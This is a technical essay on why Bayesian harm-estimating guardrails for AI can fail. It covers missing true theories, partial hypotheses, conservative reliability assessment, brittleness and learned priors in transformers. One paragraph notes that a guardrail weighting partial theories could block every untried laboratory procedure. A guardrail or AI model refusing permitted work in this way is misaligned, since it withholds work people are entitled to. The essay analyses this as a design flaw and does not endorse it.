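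Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with such priors come close to a Nash equilibrium, so no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a related oracle for agents that predict a universe containing themselves.

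These strategies are limit-computable, so a program can approximate them more and more closely but can't compute a bound on the remaining error. This may partly explain why Kosoy and Pathak, writing in October 2026, still consider the search for a general and natural class open. A guardrail has to act at a definite time, and it needs a bound on its error when it does.

Limited computation would be a problem even without other reasoners. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any family of distributions containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, partly because the physical world is computationally far more complex than the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes a similar idea by defining the environment as a computation that also simulates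 the agent.

The true theory might still have a short description, such as a few equations of physics and a starting state. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent smaller than the world could know this description but work out its consequences only very roughly. If the laboratory's system can't calculate what the equations imply for a heated flask, it can't tell how strongly the flask's behavior supports them. The true theory then has positive prior weight but contributes nothing to the harm estimate.

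### What the posterior settles on instead

If τ* is missing from the prior and the observations are independent draws, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from τ*, as Bengio and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. The divergence is measured here in nats, where one nat changes the odds by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Suppose one laboratory record in 1,000 involves an overheated mixture, and the true probability of harm in that case is 0.9. Theory A is exactly right about all the common cases but gives overheated mixtures a harm probability of only 0.01. Its divergence for an overheated mixture is

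0.9 · ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.8 nats

Averaged over 1,000 records, A's loss from this is about 0.004 nats per observation. Theory B is right about overheated mixtures but slightly wrong about the common cases, so it loses 0.01 nats per observation. This is roughly the loss from assigning a probability of 57 percent to an event that happens half the time.

A is therefore closer to the truth, so the posterior converges on A. If the two theories start equally probable, B typically drops out of a cautious set with a cutoff of 0.0005 after about 1,200 observations. The guardrail then estimates the risk from an overheated mixture at 0.01, when it is 0.9. Each accident multiplies B's odds by 90, but the thousand or so ordinary records between one overheated mixture and the next divide those odds by about 22,000.

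The divergence depends on how often the data include the dangerous case, not on how bad the harm is, so A would lose just as little if the accidents were explosions instead of minor spills. B would win if overheated mixtures made up more than about one record in 380. A laboratory could reach that proportion by running extra sealed trials with overheated mixtures, but only if someone already suspected that overheating was dangerous.

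The posterior can also fail to settle. Suppose a sealed trial heats up half the time, and the only two theories put the chance at 0.4 and 0.6, equally far from the truth. Each heated trial multiplies the odds of the second theory by 1.5, and each cool trial divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 trials, there is typically a surplus of about 30 heated or cool results, which makes one theory almost 200,000 times as probable as the other. The surplus will later reverse, and the system will become nearly certain of the other theory. If the theories disagree about harm, the guardrail will alternate between blocking the procedure and allowing it.

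In economics, a pseudo-true value is the value that an estimate from a misspecified model converges to. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian decision-maker should rely on it. In one of their examples, a researcher fits a standard curve to outcomes at several observed settings and uses it to predict outcomes at two unobserved settings. A guardrail makes a similar prediction when it assesses an untried procedure. Within the class of priors they study, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only if the prior treats misspecification as negligible. The posterior must also continue to imply that the misspecification is as small as possible, even after the data show that the model is badly wrong. Small changes to the prior can prevent this concentration.

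Andrews and colleagues also construct intervals around the pseudo-true value that widen as the model's misfit grows. These cover the true value with the stated probability when averaged over any prior that treats errors in all directions alike. Such intervals seem useful for a guardrail, but the symmetry assumption is doubtful there, because a theory that leaves out a dangerous reaction will probably underestimate harm more often than it overestimates it.

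### When a stand-in is good enough

The guardrail may not need τ* if the prior contains a suitable stand-in. A sufficient condition for this follows from the supermartingale argument behind the harm bound, but it is not a published theorem.

A stand-in s has to satisfy two requirements. For every action, it must predict at least as much harm as τ* does. And there must be a constant c above zero such that, at every time step, s gives the data at least c times the probability that τ* gives them. Bayes' rule then implies

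P(s | D) = P(s) · P(D | s) / P(D) ≥ c · P(s) · P(D | τ*) / P(D)

P(D) is the probability that the whole mixture gives to the data. The ratio P(D) / P(D | τ*) starts at 1 and does not rise on average when τ* is true, because the true probabilities cancel as they did in the earlier proof. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time step,

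P(s | D) ≥ c · δ · P(s)

If the cutoff α is below c · δ · P(s), the stand-in always belongs to the cautious set. The largest harm probability in the set is then at least as high as the true one, even though τ* has no prior weight. If P(s) = 0.01, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005, a tenth of the limit that would apply if τ* itself had a prior weight of 0.01.

The first requirement allows the stand-in to estimate harm crudely, as long as it doesn't underestimate it. One theory that gives every overheated mixture a 0.95 probability of harm could stand in for many detailed chemistries in which the probability is lower. But if the data include whether harm occurred, exaggerating its probability also makes the theory's predictions worse. If the true probability is 0.9, predicting 0.95 increases the theory's expected log loss by about 0.02 nats per overheated mixture, or about 20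 nats after a thousand.

The second requirement is therefore fragile. A theory that loses 0.01 nats per observation typically gives the data about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, times their true probability after 1,000 observations. After 10,000, the factor is e⁻¹⁰⁰. If the loss continues at any steady rate, no constant c above zero works forever.

The requirement is easier to meet over a limited period if the theory is very accurate. A stand-in whose only error is to assign a probability of 0.500001 instead of 0.5 loses about 2 × 10⁻¹² nats per observation, or one nat every 500 billion observations. Such accuracy might be realistic for a narrow device with well-understood physics. But if the stand-in lost 0.01 nats per observation and had a prior weight of 0.01, even 1,000 observations would require α to be below roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸. The actual ratio also varies around its typical value, so the designer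 would have to choose a c that holds with high probability and add the remaining chance of failure to δ.

A theory that fails the second requirement may still stay in the cautious set, because its posterior weight depends on how it compares with the other theories in the prior, not directly with the truth. If theory B were the only theory in the prior, it would stay in the cautious set forever, and the guardrail would correctly put the risk from overheated mixtures at 0.9. Adding theory A, which predicts the data better overall, eventually removes that protection. A broader prior therefore isn't always safer when the truth is missing. If the prior includes τ*, adding false theories can't invalidate the bound as long as τ* keeps enough weight for the chosen α.

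### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Theory B loses because Bayes' rule penalises its errors about the common cases. A hypothesis that covered only overheated mixtures would avoid this penalty. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses hypotheses that leave some probabilities unspecified.

An agent can represent its uncertainty with a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, and judge each action by its lowest expected reward over the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates this with a choice between two urns. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and the second contains an unknown mixture of red and one other colour. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour gives red a probability of 0.5 for both urns, and so would pay up to $50 for a ticket on either urn that pays $100 if a red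 ball is drawn. People often treat the two urns differently. An agent whose credal set allows any probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7 for the second urn would pay at most $30 for a ticket on that urn.

Appel and Kosoy apply the idea to learning. In their framework, a hypothesis gives each action a credal set of outcome distributions. The outcome may come from any distribution in the set, and which one it comes from can change from round to round and depend on the agent's past actions. In their example of a household robot, ordinary probabilities can describe fairly well how objects move, but describing the people in the house requires a set of distributions, partly because they react to the robot in ways that are hard to predict.

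Realizability then requires only that some hypothesis in the class is true, meaning that its credal sets always contain the actual distribution. Several hypotheses can be true at once. A hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true but useless, because it guarantees nothing beyond the worst possible reward.

The guarantee takes the form of a limit on regret. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could secure if it knew the true hypothesis but not the environment's choices. The regret over T rounds is

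R = T · V − (the expected total reward that the agent receives)

For a class of problems called robust linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If several hypotheses are true, the agent's average reward eventually approaches or exceeds the highest V among them. They prove a similar result for episodic reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions. The proofs do not cover whether a computer could run the algorithms in a reasonable time.

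Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for one kind of robust linear bandit. The actions and outcomes lie in balls, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations connecting an action to its average outcome. The algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes supported by its observations and chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome in that region, using a penalty instead of a sharp boundary. It repeats the action until the average observed outcome differs enough from the predicted average, then enlarges the region, which it needs to do only a logarithmic number of times. Its regret over T rounds grows at about √T, and no algorithm can do much better. According to the paper, Kosoy and Pathak first proved a weaker bound of about T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra then improved it.

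Some small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that probably no efficient algorithm exists. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This looks like a serious limitation for safety applications, since a simplex is the natural way to represent probabilities for many distinct kinds of incident. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is still hard.

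Worst-case reasoning within a hypothesis doesn't make the learner cautious about exploring. In Kosoy and Pathak's simpler T^(2/3) algorithm, if the current region contains no possible outcome for some action, the learner tries that action to find out more. In the laboratory, this would mean running the procedure it understands least. A regret of √T over a million rounds also allows about a thousand rounds of maximum loss, and even one explosion may be unacceptable. The regret bound is a guarantee about average reward in a setting where the agent can always try again, so it can't replace a bound on the harm from each action.

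*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements a version of the approach for finite problems. Its hypotheses use a-measures, which combine a probability component with an offset, and its agents plan to maximise the lowest resulting value. An advantage over classical agents in the worst case is encouraging but unsurprising, because the infra-Bayesian agents optimise for that case.

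### Bounds from partial theories

Another way to use incomplete hypotheses would be to bound harm using partial explanations, an approach mentioned earlier as a way to avoid handling whole theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such bounds might also remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to one correct model of everything, but they leave open how to derive them.

The main difficulty is scoring partial theories, because Bayes' rule requires every theory to assign a probability to every observation, and a partial theory does so for only some. One possible solution is to leave a theory's weight unchanged whenever it makes no prediction. The system then uses Bayes' rule to redistribute the combined weight of the theories that do make a prediction among themselves.

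In the laboratory, a partial theory could assign overheated mixtures a 0.9 probability of harm and make no other predictions. The common cases would then no longer shift the odds toward Theory A. If the two theories started with equal weights, the first accident with an overheated mixture would raise the odds to 90 to 1 in favor of the partial theory, and later ordinary records would not reduce them.

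The supermartingale argument also applies to this simple scheme. Suppose a partial theory gives the true probabilities whenever it makes a prediction. Then the inverse of its weight doesn't rise on average when it makes a prediction, and stays the same when it doesn't. So with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its initial value. If α is below that level, the theory stays in the cautious set, and the harm bound holds for every action whose harm the theory does not underestimate. Like the stand-in condition, this result is derived from the earlier proof and is not a published theorem.

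A practical method would need much more than this. The partial theory has to be exactly right whenever it makes a prediction, or lose very little in total, so stand-ins are still fragile within this narrower domain. Whether it makes a prediction also has to be settled before the result is known. Real partial explanations often concern only one feature of an observation, such as the temperature but not the colour of a mixture, and this scheme doesn't cover them.

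Overcaution is already a problem with complete theories, and incomplete ones would make it harder to control. A theory that predicts only that one untried procedure will cause an explosion makes no predictions about the existing data, so it keeps its initial weight indefinitely. With a low enough α, such theories could block every procedure the laboratory has not yet tried.

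## Safety claims that hold across a set of priors

An assessor approving a safety claim can rarely defend one exact prior. In the laboratory example, the assessor might be able to argue that the dangerous theory should have a probability of at least 1 percent, but probably couldn't show why it should be 1 percent instead of 3. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method from the assessment of safety-critical software, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor reports the least favourable posterior that any of them produces.

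*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the need for this with the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The original requirement allowed the software in the reactor's main protection system to fail on at most one in 10,000 demands (occasions when the software has to act). Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the one in 10,000 figure could treat the one in 1,000 figure as certain.

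This step can fail badly. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that the failure probability is below 0.00001 and will say nothing more. The least favourable prior puts probability 0.99 on a failure probability of 0.00001 and 0.01 on certain failure. The next demand then fails with probability 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01, which is ten times the supposedly safe figure of 0.001. Testing helps a great deal, because a single success rules out certain failure. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the probability that the next demand fails is about 0.000014 under the least favourable prior.

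### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose software with an unknown failure probability x passes 3,000 trials, and the claim is that x is at most 0.001. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability x, the software passes them all with probability (1 − x)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.05 when x is 0.001. The confidence in the claim that the trials justify depends on the prior for x.

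| Prior for the failure probability | Confidence in the claim before the trials | Confidence after 3,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.9 at zero, 0.1 just above 0.001 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 at 0.0001, 0.1 just above 0.001 | 90% | 99.3% |
| 0.9 at 0.001, 0.1 just above it | 90% | 90% |
| Nothing above 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the 100 percent confidence comes entirely from the prior, which assumes the claim is true by excluding every failure probability that would make it false. The confidence would still be 100 percent if the software had failed most of the trials.

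The second row shows the result of conservative Bayesian inference when an assessor can justify only a 0.9 probability that the software is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, use "perfect" to mean that the software will never fail in a specific operating environment. The assessor has said nothing about the other 0.1, so the least favourable prior puts it at a failure probability just above 0.001, because software that fails much more often than that would probably have failed during the test. The posterior confidence is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 99.5 percent.

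The uniform prior's 95 percent depends on a strong assumption, even though the prior looks more neutral. It in effect assumes that software that doesn't meet the claim is usually far from meeting it, because it puts almost all of its probability on software so unreliable that 3,000 successes would be practically impossible. Another prior could put a probability of 0.001 on a failure probability of exactly 0.001 and the other 0.999 on values just above it. Both priors give the claim a probability of 0.1 percent before the trials, but with the second prior it is still about 0.1 percent afterward.

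The fourth row applies to an assessor whose only justified belief is 90 percent confidence in the claim itself. One prior that fits this belief puts the failure rates of acceptable and unacceptable software so close together that no realistic number of trials can distinguish them. To learn from testing, the assessor needs some confidence that the failure rate is well below the one they want to claim.

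### The price of leaving out detail

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for a related claim, that the software will handle its next m demands without failing. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and assigns a probability to each. Salako and Muhammad prove that the least favourable prior concentrates each interval's probability at a single point, and derive equations for those points. As the intervals narrow, the result approaches the one from a fully specified prior.

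Salako and Muhammad also measure how much a safety claim depends on details of an ordinary prior that an assessor might be unable to defend. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 successes in a row give a 99 percent probability that the next 46 demands will also succeed. They then keep only the prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that matches those probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 successes. If one failure occurs during testing, the uniform prior requires 9,229 demands and the conservative method requires 52,320. In both cases, assuming the uniform prior's shape within the three ranges reduces the required testing by more than 40,000 demands.

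A failure can also make the conservative result useless. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines evidence that software is fault-free with evidence about its failure probability. As Salako and Muhammad explain, if the assessor states only a probability that the software is fault-free, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, and it stays there. The failure shows that the software has a fault, and nothing else the assessor believes rules out software that almost always fails. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is probably very reliable even if it has faults.

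No single prior is the most cautious for every purpose. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, took the least favourable prior for the expected failure rate and used it to calculate confidence in an upper limit on that rate. The result was too optimistic. Using the least favourable prior for that confidence to calculate the expected failure rate was also too optimistic. Giving an AI system one pessimistic prior therefore can't make it conservative about everything. The system would have to search for the least favourable prior for each question.

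### Autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to road tests of autonomous vehicles and compared it with a widely cited classical statistical analysis by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By RAND's calculation, autonomous vehicles must drive 275 million miles without a fatality for testers to show with 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

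The conservative calculation assumes that the developers aim for a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the vehicle meets this goal needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out only 10 percent confident needs 476 million. Both calculations also assume that the rate can't be below one in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or engine can always fail.

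The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the prior confidence of 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. That seems plausible for a backup of this kind, but 90 percent is a lot of confidence to have in a rate a hundred times better than human drivers achieve. No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is lower than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below that goal.

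Once fatalities occur, the conservative method requires many more miles of driving than the alternatives. Claiming a fatality rate 20 percent below that of human drivers after 43 fatalities requires 6.4 billion miles under a uniform prior and 78.9 billion under the conservative method.

Changes in the vehicle or its surroundings also weaken the evidence. Suppose the vehicle has driven the 69 million miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the vehicle is at least as safe there, no further testing is needed. With 99 percent confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles, and with 80 percent, about 170 million. The least favourable prior assigns the remaining probability to a vehicle that is nearly perfect in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second. Driving in the first city can't rule out this possibility and eventually makes it more probable,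 so beyond some point extra miles there increase the number needed in the second city. The same calculation applies to a software update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which adopts the method, likewise requires the tests supporting a reliability claim to use the same version of the software.

### Beliefs held with certainty

Even a partial description of a prior usually assigns probability 1 to a few statements, such as that the fatality rate is no lower than some minimum. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that these statements restrict the prior's support. They recommend that an assessor who is unwilling to exclude a region weaken the limit, possibly to zero, and check whether the conclusion changes.

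They show how much such limits can matter using the example of a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor is certain only that the combined probability of these failures is at least some tiny amount. After a long run without failures, the worst-case confidence in the monitor reaches 95 percent. A single false alarm then drops it to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. This happens because, under one of the priors that fit the assessor's beliefs, every sufficiently reliable monitor fails only by missing dangers, so a false alarm rules out all the reliable ones.

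If the log records only that a failure occurred, the same assessor can regain 95 percent confidence with further successes. The less detailed log therefore leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though using it may look cautious. An assessor who can justify a separate minimum for each kind of failure avoids the permanent zero, but recovery may take as many as 10¹³ further successes, about a thousand times the number calculated from the less detailed log.

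The assumption that trials are independent is another belief held with certainty. When Salako and Muhammad allow some doubt about it, the worst-case confidence rises at first as failure-free trials accumulate, but later falls towards zero. An unreliable monitor would also produce a very long run of successes if it happened to stay in easy conditions. In the example with 3,000 trials, the prior covered only the failure probability, so the calculation did not include this kind of doubt.

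### Brittleness

The results get much worse if the priors in the set can also disagree about how each theory generates its data. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) study priors that agree on a finite number of features, such as some averages. They show that, under fairly mild conditions, these priors can lead to almost any possible posterior conclusion. The main conditions are that the observations are continuous and very precise, and that some of the permitted distributions give the actual observations almost no probability.

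The same mechanism can occur in a laboratory measurement. Suppose a thermometer records the temperature of a mixture to nine decimal places, and the benign theory spreads its probability evenly over a range of ten degrees. Each possible reading then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If we alter the benign theory by moving the actual reading's 10⁻¹⁰ to other readings, the theory gives the data zero probability, and the posterior of the dangerous theory rises from 0.01 to 1. If we make the same change to the dangerous theory instead, its posterior drops to 0. Either change is too small to notice by comparing the averages of the original and altered theories, or even by measuring the total variation distance between them.

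Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan respond to the objection that such a prior is contrived because it depends on a reading nobody has seen yet. They answer that this would also be grounds for dismissing Bayesian sensitivity analysis, which checks how much conclusions vary over a set of priors. Salako and Muhammad similarly argue that an assessor could not have known to choose one of their least favourable priors before the test, but could have held it, because it fits everything the assessor can justify.

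This criticism seems right against anyone who relies on a few shared features to show that a prior is safe. It is weaker against a specific prior that its designer published before the data came in, because the designer can't have tailored it to the data. The theorem gives no reason to think such a prior is wrong, but it means that matching a few averages is no evidence that the prior is right.

Another reply is to use less precise data. If the system rounds the temperature to the nearest degree, the benign theory gives the rounded reading a probability of about 0.1, and moving 10⁻¹⁰ of probability changes the odds by only one part in a billion. But rounding also discards information that might distinguish a real danger. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan see this conflict as general, because a system learns from differences in how probable the theories make the data, and those differences also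 produce the brittleness. According to *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), Bayesian methods don't seem to be the main cause of the problem, so switching methods may not remove it.

The example with 3,000 trials avoids these problems because every prior in it uses the same formula, (1 − x)³⁰⁰⁰, for the probability of the data. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so we can rely on it only as far as we have reason to think they are.

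### Sets of priors that learn nothing

If a set includes every possible prior, the range of posteriors never narrows, because for each answer the set contains a prior that is certain of it. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a weaker condition called near-ignorance, which lets the initial probability of each outcome lie anywhere between 0 and 1 but leaves out the priors that are completely certain.

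A safety claim can hold across a set of priors when the system observes the outcomes directly. In one standard version, each prior is equivalent to having already seen two imaginary trials, divided in any proportion between successes and failures. Before any data, the probability that the next trial fails can be anything between 0 and 1, depending on the prior. After 3,000 successes, it lies between 0 and 2/3,002, or about 0.0007.

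However, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2007), in *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, show that learning can stop when the quantity of interest is hidden and the system has only indirect evidence of it. They argue that the quantity is hidden in by far the most common situation in practice, and that typical statistical problems easily meet their condition for learning to stop.

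Suppose the monitor in our example mistakes one failure in 1,000 for a success. If the software always failed, the monitor would still report 3,000 successes in a row with probability 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰. This is above zero, and the set contains priors so close to certainty of failure that even 3,000 reported successes would barely lower the probability of failure. For any one of these priors, enough reported successes would eventually make failure improbable. But for any number of trials, the set contains priors under which failure would still be almost certain, so the upper bound on the probability of failure stays at 1.

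The follow-up, *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009), attributes the problem mainly to these nearly certain priors. It suggests using sets of priors that exclude them. Such sets would allow learning but would no longer represent ignorance. Conservative Bayesian inference does this when it requires, say, a prior probability of 0.9 that the system meets an ambitious engineering goal. An assessor therefore can't avoid substantive beliefs by enlarging the set of priors.

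### False confidence

Even when a posterior responds to data, it may regularly give high confidence to a false safety claim. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) discusses a theorem that Balch and colleagues proved in 2019 about posteriors that spread their probability over a continuum. For any level of confidence and any frequency below 100 percent, such a posterior can give some false hypothesis more than that confidence, more often than that frequency.

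For example, suppose a mixture explodes only if its temperature is within 0.1 degrees of 70. The system starts with a uniform prior over a wide range of temperatures and uses a thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The posterior probability that the temperature is in the dangerous range is at most about 1.6 percent, whatever the thermometer reads. Even if the temperature really is 70, the system will be at least about 98.4 percent confident that the mixture is safe, and a guardrail with a 5 percent threshold will always allow the procedure. With a thermometer ten times less accurate, the system's confidence would rise to at least about 99.8 percent.

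Martin rejects the objection that false confidence affects only trivial hypotheses. Small sets of values can contain the truth, and he argues that ordinary-looking hypotheses are affected too. But the uniform prior isn't always a mistake. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) explains that Bayesian conclusions are reliable over repeated use if the prior matches the process that generates the true values, but can mislead if the prior is just a convenient default.

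Martin's alternative replaces the posterior with a measure of how compatible the data are with a hypothesis. For a reading of 72 degrees, the compatibility of the dangerous range is about 0.7, and for a reading of 85 it is about 0.003. If a guardrail blocks whenever this value is above 0.05, it will allow a dangerous mixture at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the mixture's temperature within the dangerous range. But it also blocks every reading within about 10 degrees of 70, a band roughly a hundred times as wide as the dangerous range. A better thermometer narrows that band, whereas a worse one made the procedure look safer under the uniform prior.

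Liu and colleagues keep the Bayesian calculation but adjust its credible regions, the ranges of values that are likely under the posterior, until they contain the true value at least as often as they should. This protects against a bad prior because the adjusted regions must meet that standard for every possible true value. The method still requires a correct model of how each value produces the data, so an unsuspected fault in a thermometer could make the regions miss the true value too often.

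## Learned priors and the dangers they leave out

So far, somebody has written each prior down. In a large AI system, much of the prior would instead come from training, so nobody could look up the probability it assigns to a particular danger.

The most familiar way to learn a prior is pretraining. A network that learns to predict sequences from many tasks also learns which tasks to expect. Given a few examples of a task in its input, it can often continue the pattern with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) treats this as Bayesian inference with the mix of training tasks as the prior. In meta-learning, an engineer explicitly fits a prior to data from earlier, related tasks. A network also has a prior of sorts before any training, because its random starting weights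 favour some functions over others and its architecture rules some out. For example, a network that reads only the last 256 measurements gives zero probability to any theory in which an earlier measurement matters.

A system with a learned prior can miss a danger in two ways. The prior may omit the danger, in which case exact Bayesian reasoning would miss it too. Or the exact posterior may include the danger, but the network that approximates the posterior leaves it out. The harm estimate is too low in both cases, but a better approximation helps only in the second.

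### Training on too few tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on omitted tasks. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each task was a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with an input list x and an output equal to w · x plus noise, and had to predict the next output. The researchers drew M tasks at random before training and trained the network only on those.

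They compared the network with two ideal predictors. One is a Bayesian whose prior gives each of the M training tasks a weight of 1/M and every other task zero. Its estimate of w is a weighted average of the training tasks:

ŵ = Σ wᵢ · exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other predictor is ridge regression, which is optimal if w is drawn from a normal distribution.

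With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the Bayesian with the short list, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Extra training data per task pushed the network towards the Bayesian with the short list when the number of tasks was below a threshold, somewhere between about 16,000 and 33,000, and towards ridge regression when it was above.

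The training objective always favoured a prior limited to the training tasks, since a Bayesian predictor with that prior makes the smallest possible training error. The network handled new tasks only because it failed to reach this optimum. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold of task variety at which the network began to handle new tasks, while extra layers or wider internal representations raised it. This seems worrying for safety because it suggests that a larger network needs more varied training before it stops treating its training tasks as the only ones possible.

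*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why networks miss the optimum and shows that the good behaviour may not last. It models training as a competition between the two predictors. Memorising the list gives a lower training error, but a longer list is more complex, and networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. As training continues, the difference in error matters more. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the network therefore starts by generalising to new tasks and later switches to its memorised list. With three fitted parameters, the model closely predicted the outputs of transformers in three settings, including one that required inferring the contents of an urn from the balls drawn.

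Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found the same pattern with Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They infer that above a second threshold in the number of chains, the network should keep generalising however long it trains. They infer this because the period of generalisation lengthens as the number of chains approaches the threshold, roughly quadrupling each time the remaining distance halves. A developer who tests a network on unfamiliar tasks halfway through training could therefore get a reassuring result that no longer holds at the end.

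The number of tasks is only one measure of diversity. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented tasks as directions in ten dimensions and trained networks only on directions within some angle of a fixed one. An exact Bayesian whose prior covers only those directions can never estimate one outside the training region, and can at best choose the nearest one inside. Networks trained on angles up to about 120 degrees also did poorly outside their region, but those trained on wider regions did well in every direction, including almost opposite the fixed one. With noisy data, the threshold was about 135 degrees.

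This is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions most directions lie at nearly a right angle to any given one. A region of 120 degrees therefore already contains about 94 percent of all directions, and one of 135 degrees contains more than 99 percent. The missing tasks also follow the same linear rule as the rest. A dangerous reaction that works differently from everything in the training data may be much harder to learn. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in synthetic experiments that a transformer struggled to learn new kinds of function from examples (*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*). It behaved as if it had chosen a function from its training range and adjusted it to fit.

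### Rare tasks and unfamiliar combinations

As with hand-written priors, a small weight for the true task delays learning. Azizian and Hasan prove that after T examples, the average distance between the posterior and the true task θ* is at most about

C · ln(1/π(θ*)) / T

where π(θ*) is the task's prior weight (or its density, if tasks form a continuum) and C is a constant, plus a term that hardly depends on the prior. Reducing the weight from 0.01 to one in a million triples the logarithm, so the bound requires about three times as many examples. If the weight is zero, the error no longer shrinks to nothing.

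The tails of the training distribution therefore matter a great deal. For a task at distance 100 from the centre, the leading term in the numerator is about 10,000 under a normal distribution, but only 18 under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails are much heavier. However, a network needs more training tasks to learn a heavy-tailed prior. In Azizian and Hasan's regression experiments, heavy tails helped with distant tasks when training tasks were unlimited, but the advantage disappeared when there were few.

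That theorem assumes a network that has learned the exact Bayesian predictor. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, allow for training error. They prove that a pretrained transformer can remain accurate when the mix of tasks changes, provided that the new tasks lie within the support of the training prior. One term of their error bound is proportional to

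√( (χ² + 1) · ε )

Here ε is the network's average excess error on the training mix, and χ² measures how far the new mix differs from the old one. If a danger makes up a fraction p of the training tasks and the new mix contains nothing else, χ² + 1 equals 1/p. For a danger that appears in one training task in a million, ε would have to be a million times smaller to give the same guarantee as before. If the danger never appears in training, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless.

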